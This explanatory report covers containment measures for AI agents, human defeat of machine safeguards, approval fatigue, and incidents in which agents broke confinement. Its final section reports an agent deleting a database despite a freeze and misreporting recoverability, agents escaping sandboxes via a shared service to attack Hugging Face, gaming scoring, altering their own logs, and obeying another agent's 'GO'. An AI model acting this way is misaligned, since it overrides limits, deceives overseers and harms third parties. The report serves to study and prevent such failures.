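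Cutting off an agent's access at the wrong moment can also cause harm, just as cutting power to an electromagnet makes it drop its load. If the agent refunds a customer but loses access before it records the refund, the next agent may pay the customer again. Unless the agent is doing damage, it should finish or reverse the current step before it loses its credential.

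## Can dangerous actions be put out of an agent's reach?

An action-space limit is a rule, enforced outside the model, that fixes which actions and values an agent can choose. If it excludes deletion, the agent has no delete command to send to a database. A credential that doesn't allow deletions takes effect later, because the agent can still send the command and the database rejects it. The agent may then look for another credential, or for a program that can delete the records on its behalf.

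Withholding access fails when the agent obtains a broader credential, and removing an action doesn't help if a permitted action has the same effect. For example, an agent with no delete command can still destroy a record if it is allowed to overwrite every field with a blank. Since the two protections fail for different reasons, it makes sense to use both.

### Fewer and smaller actions

Suppose a laboratory uses an agent to order supplies, maintain a database of 5,000 samples and run a heating block, a small heater that holds tubes. The quickest way to set this up is to give the agent a command line, which accepts almost any instruction the computer can carry out. A list of forbidden commands would have to cover every way of writing a harmful one.

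The laboratory could instead give the agent just three tools: order an item, edit a sample's record and set the heater. The agent can't do anything else unless a programmer adds a tool for it, so a person has to do the unusual jobs. Each tool also has to be as narrow as it looks. A "search the database" tool that accepts any database command could also be used to change or delete records.

Limiting the values a tool accepts restricts the agent further. The ordering tool might accept only items from a catalogue of 200, in quantities from 1 to 20. The agent then can't order 2,000 boxes of gloves by mistake, though it can still order the wrong gloves. Such limits work well for numbers and fixed lists but are of little use for the text of an email, where almost any harmful sentence would pass the same checks as a harmless one.

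Small actions add up, so the laboratory also needs caps on rate and amount. If each order can cost up to *m*, the agent can place *r* orders an hour, and the staff need *t* hours to notice a problem, the most it can waste is

*m* × *r* × *t*

If an agent can place 30 orders an hour of up to $100 each, and a problem takes four hours to notice, the agent could lose up to $12,000. A daily cap of $500 limits the loss to $500 for each day the problem goes unnoticed. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because five copies with separate caps could spend $2,500 a day.

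### Changes that can wait or be undone

Some sandboxes hold back changed files until someone accepts them, and the laboratory can stage changes to its database in the same way. Suppose the agent means to correct one label, but its draft changes 4,812 of the 5,000 records. A reviewer can tell from the count alone that something is wrong, and a simple program could hold back any draft that changes more than 50 records. Staging is much weaker against small mistakes, because one wrong digit in one record looks just like a correction.

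If the laboratory keeps old versions of its records, it can also undo changes it has already accepted. But this doesn't reverse what people did in the meantime, such as throwing away a sample because of a wrong label.

Delayed execution helps with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an order to a supplier. The software holds the agent's order for a set time, during which people can cancel it. The delay has to be at least as long as the time between checks. If the software holds each order for 30 minutes and a person checks the queue once an hour, about half the orders will go out unseen. Some actions, such as switching off the heater, should always take effect immediately.

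### Shields and masks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has to try bad actions to learn, so researchers often put a check between the program and the world. A mask removes unsafe actions before the program chooses, while a shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

Both need an exact definition of "unsafe". Let *T*(*s*, *a*) be the set of situations that could follow if the program takes action *a* in situation *s*. Let *W* be a set of harmless situations, in each of which at least one action is certain to keep the program inside *W*. The permitted actions are then

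*A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) = { *a* : *T*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *W* }

*W* must also exclude situations that are harmless now but lead to harm whatever the program does next. For example, a car ten metres from a wall at 100 km/h hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

The heating block works as a small example. Its samples must not get hotter than 80 °C. Every minute, the agent sets the heater to off, low or high, which warms the samples by 0, 5 or 10 °C, and the heat takes a minute to arrive. (The example ignores cooling.) If the samples are at temperature *T*, the last setting will still add *h*, and the new setting will add *a*, the new setting is safe when

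*T* + *h* + *a* ≤ 80

Suppose the samples are at 70 °C and about to warm by another 5 °C. The table is based on the assumption that the agent would choose high 60% of the time if left alone.

| Setting | Resulting temperature | Agent alone | With a mask | With a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 75 °C | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Low | 80 °C | 30% | 75% | 90% |
| High | 85 °C | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The mask deletes "high" and scales up the other two probabilities in proportion. The shield here replaces every "high" with "low", the nearest safe setting. Either way, the samples stay at or below 80 °C. A check that covered only the next minute would have allowed all three settings, because the samples will be at 75 °C in a minute whichever one the agent picks.

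The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the model are right. If someone uses tubes with half as much liquid, the samples may heat up twice as fast. At 70 °C with no heat on its way, the shield calculates that "high" will bring them to 80 °C and allows it, but they reach 90 °C. A thermometer that reads 5 °C too low would let them reach 85 °C. The shield registers no violation in either case.

To be cautious, the laboratory could have the shield assume that every tube is half full. But then the shield would prevent full tubes heated from 20 °C from going above 75 °C, which would rule out an experiment that needs 80 °C. A more accurate model, or a sensor that measures how full the tubes are, would let the laboratory use a smaller safety margin.

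Training behind a shield also has a drawback. If the program never encounters the results of overheating and loses no reward when the shield intervenes, training gives it no reason to avoid "high", and it may choose that setting as soon as someone runs it without the shield.

An AI agent's actions are tool calls. The software that runs a language model can mask them by excluding any text that doesn't form a permitted call, and a checker outside the model can shield them by blocking or changing a call. Nobody can supply a complete model of a company's network, customers and suppliers, so formal guarantees are realistic only for small, well-understood parts of an agent's work. The $500 spending cap qualifies because it is a shield that needs only the amount the agent has spent today and the price of the next order.

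### Harmless actions in a harmful order

Suppose the laboratory adds a fourth tool, which seals tubes. Sealing a tube is harmless, and so is heating an open one, but heating a sealed tube can make it burst. A checker that examines each tool call separately would approve the sealing and then the heating.

An agent with 20 possible actions can perform 20<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 trillion, different sequences of ten steps, which is too many to review. It is much easier to forbid the dangerous situation, with a rule such as "never heat a sealed tube above 60 °C". That rule covers every sequence that would lead to the situation, including those nobody has thought of.

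The checker then has to keep a record of which tubes are sealed, and that record can be wrong. If a technician presses a cap on by hand, the checker still treats the tube as open. If one agent seals the tube in the morning and another heats it in the afternoon, neither agent's own history looks suspicious, so the checker has to track the tube's history instead of each agent's. Someone also has to know that sealed tubes burst when heated, because there won't be a rule against a combination that no one recognises as dangerous.

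### Language models that operate equipment

Language models already run laboratory equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers access to a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices.

Anthropic explains that each device gets a driver, a program that translates between the device and the computer. The driver has simple commands for reading or writing a value, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". It also produces a reference file for the agent, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits will be enforced.

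The driver is a good place for such limits because every command to the device passes through it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, reports that MHS works with any language model, including open-source models and those from other companies. A limit that relied on one model's good behaviour would not cover the others.

Agents can also write scripts that chain commands together, so that devices run faster than the model can reason. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and watched the beam through a camera until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command. Such a script is more predictable than a model that decides each step as it goes, but the model doesn't reconsider each step while the script runs, so the limits in the driver matter more.

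In one impressive early result, an agent at the quantum-computing company QuEra developed a controller that returns a laser to its exact frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. When the controller fails, a person has to step in, which is acceptable for a laser. The same failure rate would be far too high for a system that keeps a robot arm away from people.

The limits are only as accurate as users' descriptions of their devices, which they give in ordinary language, either by writing the details themselves or by answering an agent's questions. Someone who forgets to mention that half-full tubes heat faster will get a file with a limit that is too generous. Anthropic doesn't explain who checks the limits, but it acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. When protein samples foamed at the biotech company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to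 see that the errors were a physical problem and not a software bug. A model that misreads a problem like this could repeat a command that is within every limit and still ruin the samples.

Limits on individual devices also don't prevent collisions between them. A robot arm and a liquid handler, a machine that dispenses measured amounts of liquid, can both stay within their own limits and still hit each other. A doctoral student at the University of Washington used MHS to build an integration that lets them pass plates to each other without colliding. Each such pair needs a rule that covers both machines, like the rule about sealing and heating.

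eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's announcement gives no details on authentication, permissions, network isolation, audit logs or protecting the drivers from tampering. The lack of detail on driver protection is the most serious gap for action-space limits, because an intruder who can change the driver can also change the limits. Anthropic plans to develop more safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard open source, so some of these gaps may close.

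### What European law will require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery, including machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. It was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the date to 20 January 2027.

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". The limit on movement resembles a robot's restricted space. The limit on the task also rules out actions that could do harm within that space, such as stirring a hot liquid when the arm is only meant to carry plates.

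People must also be able to correct such a machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If an agent could loosen a driver's limits, the driver would probably break this rule.

It is less clear whether an ordinary language model counts as "self-evolving". The model usually stays the same between updates, but an agent that writes and saves new scripts changes how the machine behaves. The regulation's rules on modifications may matter sooner. Anyone who changes a machine, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee may have to assess its safety again. This applies if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and the machine then needs significant new protection. Connecting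 an agent to an existing robot arm could easily meet these conditions.

Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour face a stricter assessment before sale, so manufacturers have a good reason to let the machine learn but keep the shield around it fixed and simple.

The EU has also exempted machinery from most of its AI Act, which has its own requirements for high-risk systems (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The EU's stated reason is that the act and the machinery regulation could overlap. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

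Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' safeguards unsettled for two years. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never brakes, with no record that would show why. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. Their concern about what the requirements will contain is fair, since the Commission still has to write them. The delay itself makes little difference, because the AI Act's own rules for AI in other regulated products also start on 2 August 2028. The limit on task and movement space applies from January 2027 regardless.

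### Taking the ability out of the model

All the measures described so far restrict what a model can do without changing the model itself. Developers can also try to train a model that lacks a dangerous ability. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Anyone can now download the model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

K3.1 Pro is an existing model, Kimi K3, with much more training. During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at breaking into software. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

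Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes it possible to measure their effect. Its test gives the model recently disclosed flaws in real software and three attempts to exploit each one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the previous model) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
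| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The extra training added 57 percentage points, and the cuts took away 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The released model still solves four out of five tasks, most likely because much of the skill comes from general programming ability. Exploiting a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as repairing one, so removing the rest of the model's ability to exploit flaws might also make it worse at programming.

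According to Maier, Moonshot didn't want an open model to push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks, which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's count, the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, so the cuts took K3.1 Pro's score from above its rival's to below it. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the released model matched a leading closed model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range.

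Removing an ability from a model also doesn't prevent harm that takes no special skill. A model that knew nothing about hacking could still order 2,000 boxes of gloves or heat a sealed tube. For an agent that a company runs itself, narrow tools and limits in the driver are therefore more dependable, and the company can correct mistakes in them the same day.

The developer of an open model can't rely on limiting its tools, because whoever downloads the model decides which tools it gets. Removing a dangerous ability from the model itself is one of the few protections a download can include. That protection may not last, since users can train the model further on the missing material, and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

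## Why do people bypass the safeguards that protect them?

A worker can disable the switch on a robot cell's gate, and the user of an AI agent can turn off its sandbox or approve its requests without reading them. Safety engineers call this defeating a safeguard, which means disabling or bypassing it so that the machine runs without protection it needs. Muting a light curtain while a pallet passes doesn't count, because the designer planned it.

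### How often people defeat machine guards

German accident statistics don't record whether someone had bypassed a machine guard, so Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed people with firsthand knowledge of metalworking plants. They received 940 short questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people attending safety courses.

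On average, respondents in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) estimated that people had defeated just under 37% of the protective devices on machines, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

Nobody counted the devices, so the 37% is an informed opinion. It could be too high, because people remember bad cases, or too low, because factories prepare for inspections, as Ajin did in Alabama.

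DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a later survey, run from 2020 to 2022 across many industries. The 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated safeguard, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. In wood and metal companies, the estimate was 39.6%.

The 39.6% can't be compared directly with the 37% from 2006, because the later survey asked about machines instead of devices. If someone has defeated one of a machine's three guards, the whole machine counts as defeated, but only a third of its devices do. The later figure could therefore mean that a much smaller share of devices was defeated than in 2006. Most respondents (57.3%) thought the practice had become less common over the past decade, while 18.5% thought it had become more common. A decline is likely, but the surveys can't establish its size. DGUV found respondents through trade fairs,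 magazines and social media, which tends to attract people who already care about the problem.

The practice occurs outside Germany too. In a small study of computer-controlled machine tools by HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, managers and operators described defeating interlocks as the norm.

### What workers gain

The 2006 survey also covered why people defeat safeguards. In the full report, available from DGUV, 43% of the answers concern time: working faster (22%), pressure to perform (14%) and higher output (7%). Convenience was also a common answer. Ignorance of the danger or a careless attitude to it made up only about 11% of answers.

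Inspectors then examined 202 machines on which they had found a defeated safeguard. The sample favours obvious cases, since a changed software setting is harder to spot than a missing switch. Most of the machines were fairly modern, with 58% dating from 1995 or later. Defeating the safeguard took 12 minutes on average.

Some workers had little choice but to bypass a safeguard. Of the machines whose safeguards had been defeated for automatic running or setup, 30–40% provided no safe way to do the job. For example, a worker might need to watch a tool cut metal on a machine that ran only with an opaque door closed.

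In 69% of cases where people had bypassed the safeguard for a particular task, they left it bypassed when the machine went back to automatic running. A ten-minute adjustment can therefore leave a machine without the safeguard for months and endanger colleagues who don't know about it. About 5% of the operators didn't know that a safeguard on their machine had been bypassed.

Inspectors rated the resulting danger at 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), but operators rated it at only 2.53. According to the report, the ratings differ because people who have taken a risk a thousand times without injury conclude that nothing ever happens. If a shortcut causes an injury once in 10,000 uses, about nine out of ten workers who take it 1,000 times will never be hurt, and their experience will seem to confirm that it is safe. The inspectors' ratings are also opinions, but inspectors have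 seen many more machines and accidents than any one operator.

### What managers allow

Companies tolerated the defeated safeguard in almost 60% of the 202 cases, and in about 14% they expected operators to work without it. In the later survey, 36.8% of respondents from companies where managers tolerated bypassing reported an accident caused by it, compared with 17.9% at other companies. Tolerance probably does lead to accidents, but some of the difference may arise because accidents make tolerance more likely to be reported, since an investigation often reveals what managers knew.

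Manufacturers' own staff sometimes set the example by bypassing safeguards themselves. About one respondent in five had seen this happen, most often during installation and test runs. AI developers also run some tests with safeguards switched off, and in both cases the danger is that a temporary arrangement becomes normal.

Tolerating a bypassed safeguard can be a crime. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) describes an apprentice who died at a glass-grinding machine after someone removed its light barrier. A court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the removal.

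### Comparing each task with and without the guard

If people defeat guards mainly to save time or see their work, a designer can predict which guards are at risk. IFA developed a method for this, which IFA's *A new app* (2018) and IFA's *MaSeM* describe. Someone who knows the machine lists its operating modes, its safeguards, and every task that people do in the protected area. For each task they then ask:

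1. Is the task permitted in this operating mode?
2. Can a worker do it without defeating the safeguard?
3. What would the worker gain by defeating it?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the machine isn't safe, regardless of the answer to the third. Otherwise, even a small gain counts as an incentive.

The table applies the method to an invented robot cell with an interlocked gate.

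| Task | Gate switch working | Gate switch defeated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a jammed box, six times a shift | 5 minutes, mostly for the restart | 1 minute | Saves 24 minutes a shift |
| Adjust the gripper while watching it move | Impossible, because the open gate stops the robot | Possible | The cell isn't safe as designed |
| Sweep the floor after the shift | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | No incentive |

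A warning sign on the gate would not change any of these rows. A faster restart that cut the first job to 2 minutes would reduce the time saved by defeating the switch from 24 minutes a shift to 6, and fewer jams would reduce it further. The second job needs a special operating mode with low speed and an enabling device. This job matters even if it comes up only twice a year, because whoever defeats the switch for it may not restore it.

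### What ISO 14119 requires

ISO 14119, the ISO standard for interlocks, includes this method as guidance. The standard covers ways of defeating an interlock that a designer can reasonably foresee, either by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, adhesive tape, ordinary tools and spare actuators. An actuator is the part on the gate that signals to the switch that the gate is closed.

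According to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, designers first have to meet the basic requirements for installing an interlock and check whether anyone would still have a motive to defeat it. If so, they try to remove the motive, for example by adding special modes for setting up or finding faults. They have to make the interlock harder to defeat only if a motive remains.

Coded switches make safeguards harder to bypass because they respond only to an actuator with the right code. The lowest level of coding has at most nine codes, so a spare actuator from another machine may well work, while the highest level has more than 1,000.

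Fortress Safety sells interlocks, yet argues that making them harder to defeat just moves the problem elsewhere, since a worker who can't trick the switch may remove a fence panel instead. The standard's clause on this subject has changed in the same direction. In a 2007 amendment it was about minimising "defeat possibilities", but in the 2024 edition its title refers to "the motivation to defeat".

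DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) adds that the control system can monitor its own safeguards to detect bypassing. For example, a controller could raise an alarm if a gate that workers normally open six times a shift hasn't opened all day.

There is less evidence on how well such assessments work. In *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), five safety specialists applied a related tool to 18 machines in four Quebec plants and gave it an overall satisfaction score of 82%. The tool is evidently usable, but the test didn't measure whether workers bypassed fewer safeguards afterwards.

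### Approval prompts for AI agents

In many AI agents, the software pauses and asks the user for permission before the agent does something risky. This safeguard depends entirely on the user's attention. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network.

Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic reports that this approval fatigue appeared within weeks and that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. Defeating a machine guard took 12 minutes on average, but approving a request unread takes about a second. An unread approval also looks the same in the record as a careful one.

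The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. If 990 of 1,000 requests are harmless, someone who reads them all and makes no mistakes will approve 99%. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests that users approve, which researchers could find by planting known harmful requests among ordinary ones. Anthropic's figures don't include results from such a test.

The company's first remedy was Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent work inside a boundary without asking for permission. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

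Its second remedy, called auto mode, gives most approvals to another model. This automatic reviewer catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent ran 10,000 commands, ten of them overeager, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten and also block about 40 harmless commands. A person who checked every blocked command would have about 48 to read instead of 10,000, but would never see the two overeager commands that got through. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for it.

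### New and experienced users

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it is working. Many seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the agent's overall direction, rather than becoming overconfident as the machine operators did.

This can be better supervision, since steps that each look harmless may add up to something the user doesn't want. But it works only if the user is watching and understands what the agent is doing, which Anthropic expects to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in teams. It also comes too late when a single step does lasting harm. Experienced users may also give their agents different work, so the usage data can't isolate the effect of skill.

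### When the user starts the harmful task

Approval relies on the user knowing what the task is for. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested this in a controlled exercise by sending an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request for help, with instructions ready to give to Claude Code. The employee started the task, which included, among routine steps, one that sent login credentials to an outside server. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs of the same instructions.

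The safeguards Anthropic built into the model rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had asked for the task. The company thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would also have carried them out. Another approval prompt would have helped only if the employee had read it closely and begun to doubt a request they already trusted.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings hold in such a case. These limits work no matter who was deceived, because either the credentials are out of the agent's reach or the sandbox blocks the outside server.

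### Is a tight boundary with few interruptions safer?

Suppose an agent can go wrong in ten equally likely ways, six of which involve something outside its workspace. A tight boundary without prompts blocks those six and lets the other four happen. A loose boundary with a prompt at every step blocks nothing by itself, so the user has to catch more than six of the ten to do better. In general, if the boundary blocks a share *b* of the expected harm and the user would catch a share *p*, the tight boundary is safer when

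*b* > *p*

The shares of failures should reflect cost as well as number. If six failures outside the boundary would cost $10,000 each and four inside would cost $1,000 each, the boundary prevents $60,000 of $64,000 in losses, or 94%. Few people could match that while approving a hundred requests a day. Anthropic's automatic reviewer has an 83% success rate on overeager actions, so it would also fall short if that rate applied here.

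The result is the opposite for an agent that issues refunds. Its most likely harm is a wrong refund, which its permissions allow, so *b* is close to zero. Even a tired supervisor who catches a third of the wrong refunds does better than the boundary.

The claim is therefore right for coding agents whose worst failures happen outside the workspace, but it doesn't hold in general. It also hasn't been tested directly. The 84% cut in prompts measures convenience, and a company could eliminate prompts entirely by approving everything. A direct test would compare the harm under both arrangements for similar users and tasks.

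Experience with machine guards suggests another condition. The table gives the share of respondents in the later German survey who said that people "frequently" or "permanently" defeat each type of safeguard.

| Safeguard | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked gates | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 14.9% |

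DGUV attributes the last figure to protective devices getting in the way less. This supports the case for fewer interruptions, although gates may also be easier to defeat. But almost a third of respondents said that people often defeat fixed fences, even though a fixed fence interrupts nobody during normal production. Workers presumably do so when they need to reach something behind the fence.

A sandbox can fail in the same way. If it blocks the network and the agent needs to download a software library, the user may switch off the whole sandbox and forget to turn it back on. A prompt that lets the user allow one download from one address is a safer alternative, like the special operating mode for adjusting a gripper.

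### Where human approval is worth keeping

Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare, hard to undo and within the agent's permissions, such as a large payment or an email to every customer. A fixed rule can cap the payment, but someone who knows the customer may notice that the reason for it makes no sense. That person is also more likely to read the requests if they come twice a day instead of a hundred times.

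The person approving an action must also be able to judge the request, which is easier when it describes the consequence instead of the command. Most office workers could answer "Delete 340 invoices from 2025?", but few could assess the line of code that would do it.

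## How has the confinement of AI agents failed in practice?

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software business leaders, described the case in posts on X.

### A code freeze that existed only in words

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to leave the program and its data alone. The freeze existed only as text in his conversation with the agent, and Replit's software didn't enforce it. The agent could therefore still change the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin relied on the freeze much as he might have relied on a programmer who had acknowledged the same order.

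He noticed the loss soon afterwards. The agent told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback function restored it. The lasting harm was therefore small, though a user who believed the agent could have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change anything, so users can enforce a freeze with a setting rather than rely on the agent to obey a request.

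### A test environment with a key to the live one

Separating test systems from live ones doesn't help if the agent can find a credential for both. In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent, made by the software company Cursor and running on Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working in a test environment.

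According to Crane, the agent used a credential that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. He had trusted the credential because of that narrow purpose, but the hosting company, Railway, had not restricted it to that use. Railway also kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, so one deletion removed both. PocketOS's customers went without their recent bookings until Railway recovered the data from its own separate backups.

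Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design more than the model. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, pointed to an agent with a credential that had full permissions, and to an older interface that lacked Railway's usual delay before deletion. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. The change protects customers whatever their agents do, but it does not settle how much a single credential should permit.

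### OpenAI: separate sandboxes, one shared service

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 21 July. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full capability.

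Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access. Because the agents needed to install software packages, their sandboxes could contact an internal service that fetched packages from the internet and kept copies. OpenAI described this environment as highly isolated, and later said it had tested and validated the sandbox. But the agents could leave files on the shared service, and the service was online. They used it first to exchange messages and then to get out of their sandboxes. As with the approved address that let files leave Claude Cowork, people had considered the service's intended use without considering everything else it could do.

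OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May, 54 days before the alert that ended the episode. There were several earlier chances to stop it. The table combines this account with two press reports on OpenAI's longer technical report: Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

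| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents put the shared service out of action | Staff rebuilt it, which also erased the board, and resumed testing |
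| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and linked its agents to the break-in a day later |

By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board on the rebuilt service and were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the attack before they knew where it came from.

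According to Axios, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. They also got into a few accounts on other services. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

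### How OpenAI divides the blame

OpenAI's first account called the models "hyperfocused" on solving the test and emphasised how advanced the attack was. The August account described faults in both the boundary and the models, without ranking them.

The boundary was weak because the shared service had unknown flaws, staff didn't pass on early warnings, and the software that monitors a model's written reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the safeguards in ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

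OpenAI lists four patterns in the models' behavior: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Training had encouraged some of this behavior. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it.

The choice of tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could stop and report a task as impossible would have had less reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI now trains models to stop and report such tasks.

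Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and left the board without taking part. One agent paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but continued when another posted "GO". It treated that message as authorisation, as if it had fallen for a prompt injection.

### What outsiders found and criticised

OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigate. They spent six days at the company, according to their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research. Forlini reports that they counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

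They also corrected the usual explanation of the motive. The agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. They also worked on altering the logs of their own actions. According to OpenAI, its scorer never made the check they were trying to fool, so the attack gained them nothing. The altered logs matter more for confinement, because an investigator can't rely on a record that the agent could edit.

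The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the first warnings in May and OpenAI's response from 19 July. The account of how OpenAI missed its chances therefore comes largely from the company itself. Forlini adds that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents, which makes it hard to judge whether they had clear limits.

Others criticised the disclosure. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the first announcement was publicity first and an apology second. He has a point, because OpenAI's 21 July post presented the incident partly as evidence of its models' abilities. The August report is much more candid about the company's mistakes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's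 *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI has since built network controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from opening access to the internet. It also requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If staff had classed the 27 June alert as severe, this rule would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

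### Anthropic: told there was no internet

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, spread over six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. In each incident, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

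The model was supposed to be confined to an isolated test environment that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Both relied on the isolation without checking every connection, and a network of invented companies can look too harmless to need close supervision.

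The statement in the prompt that no real websites were within reach made the mistake more dangerous, because a model that reached a real company's website had a reason to treat the company as part of the exercise. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website.

OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during tests at Irregular, again because of a misconfiguration and a fictional name that matched a real one. Two competing developers had relied on the same supplier to keep their tests offline.

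Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Its first search had overlooked some transcripts, and the omission was discovered in August, when staff were collecting material for METR. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which reported that it had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

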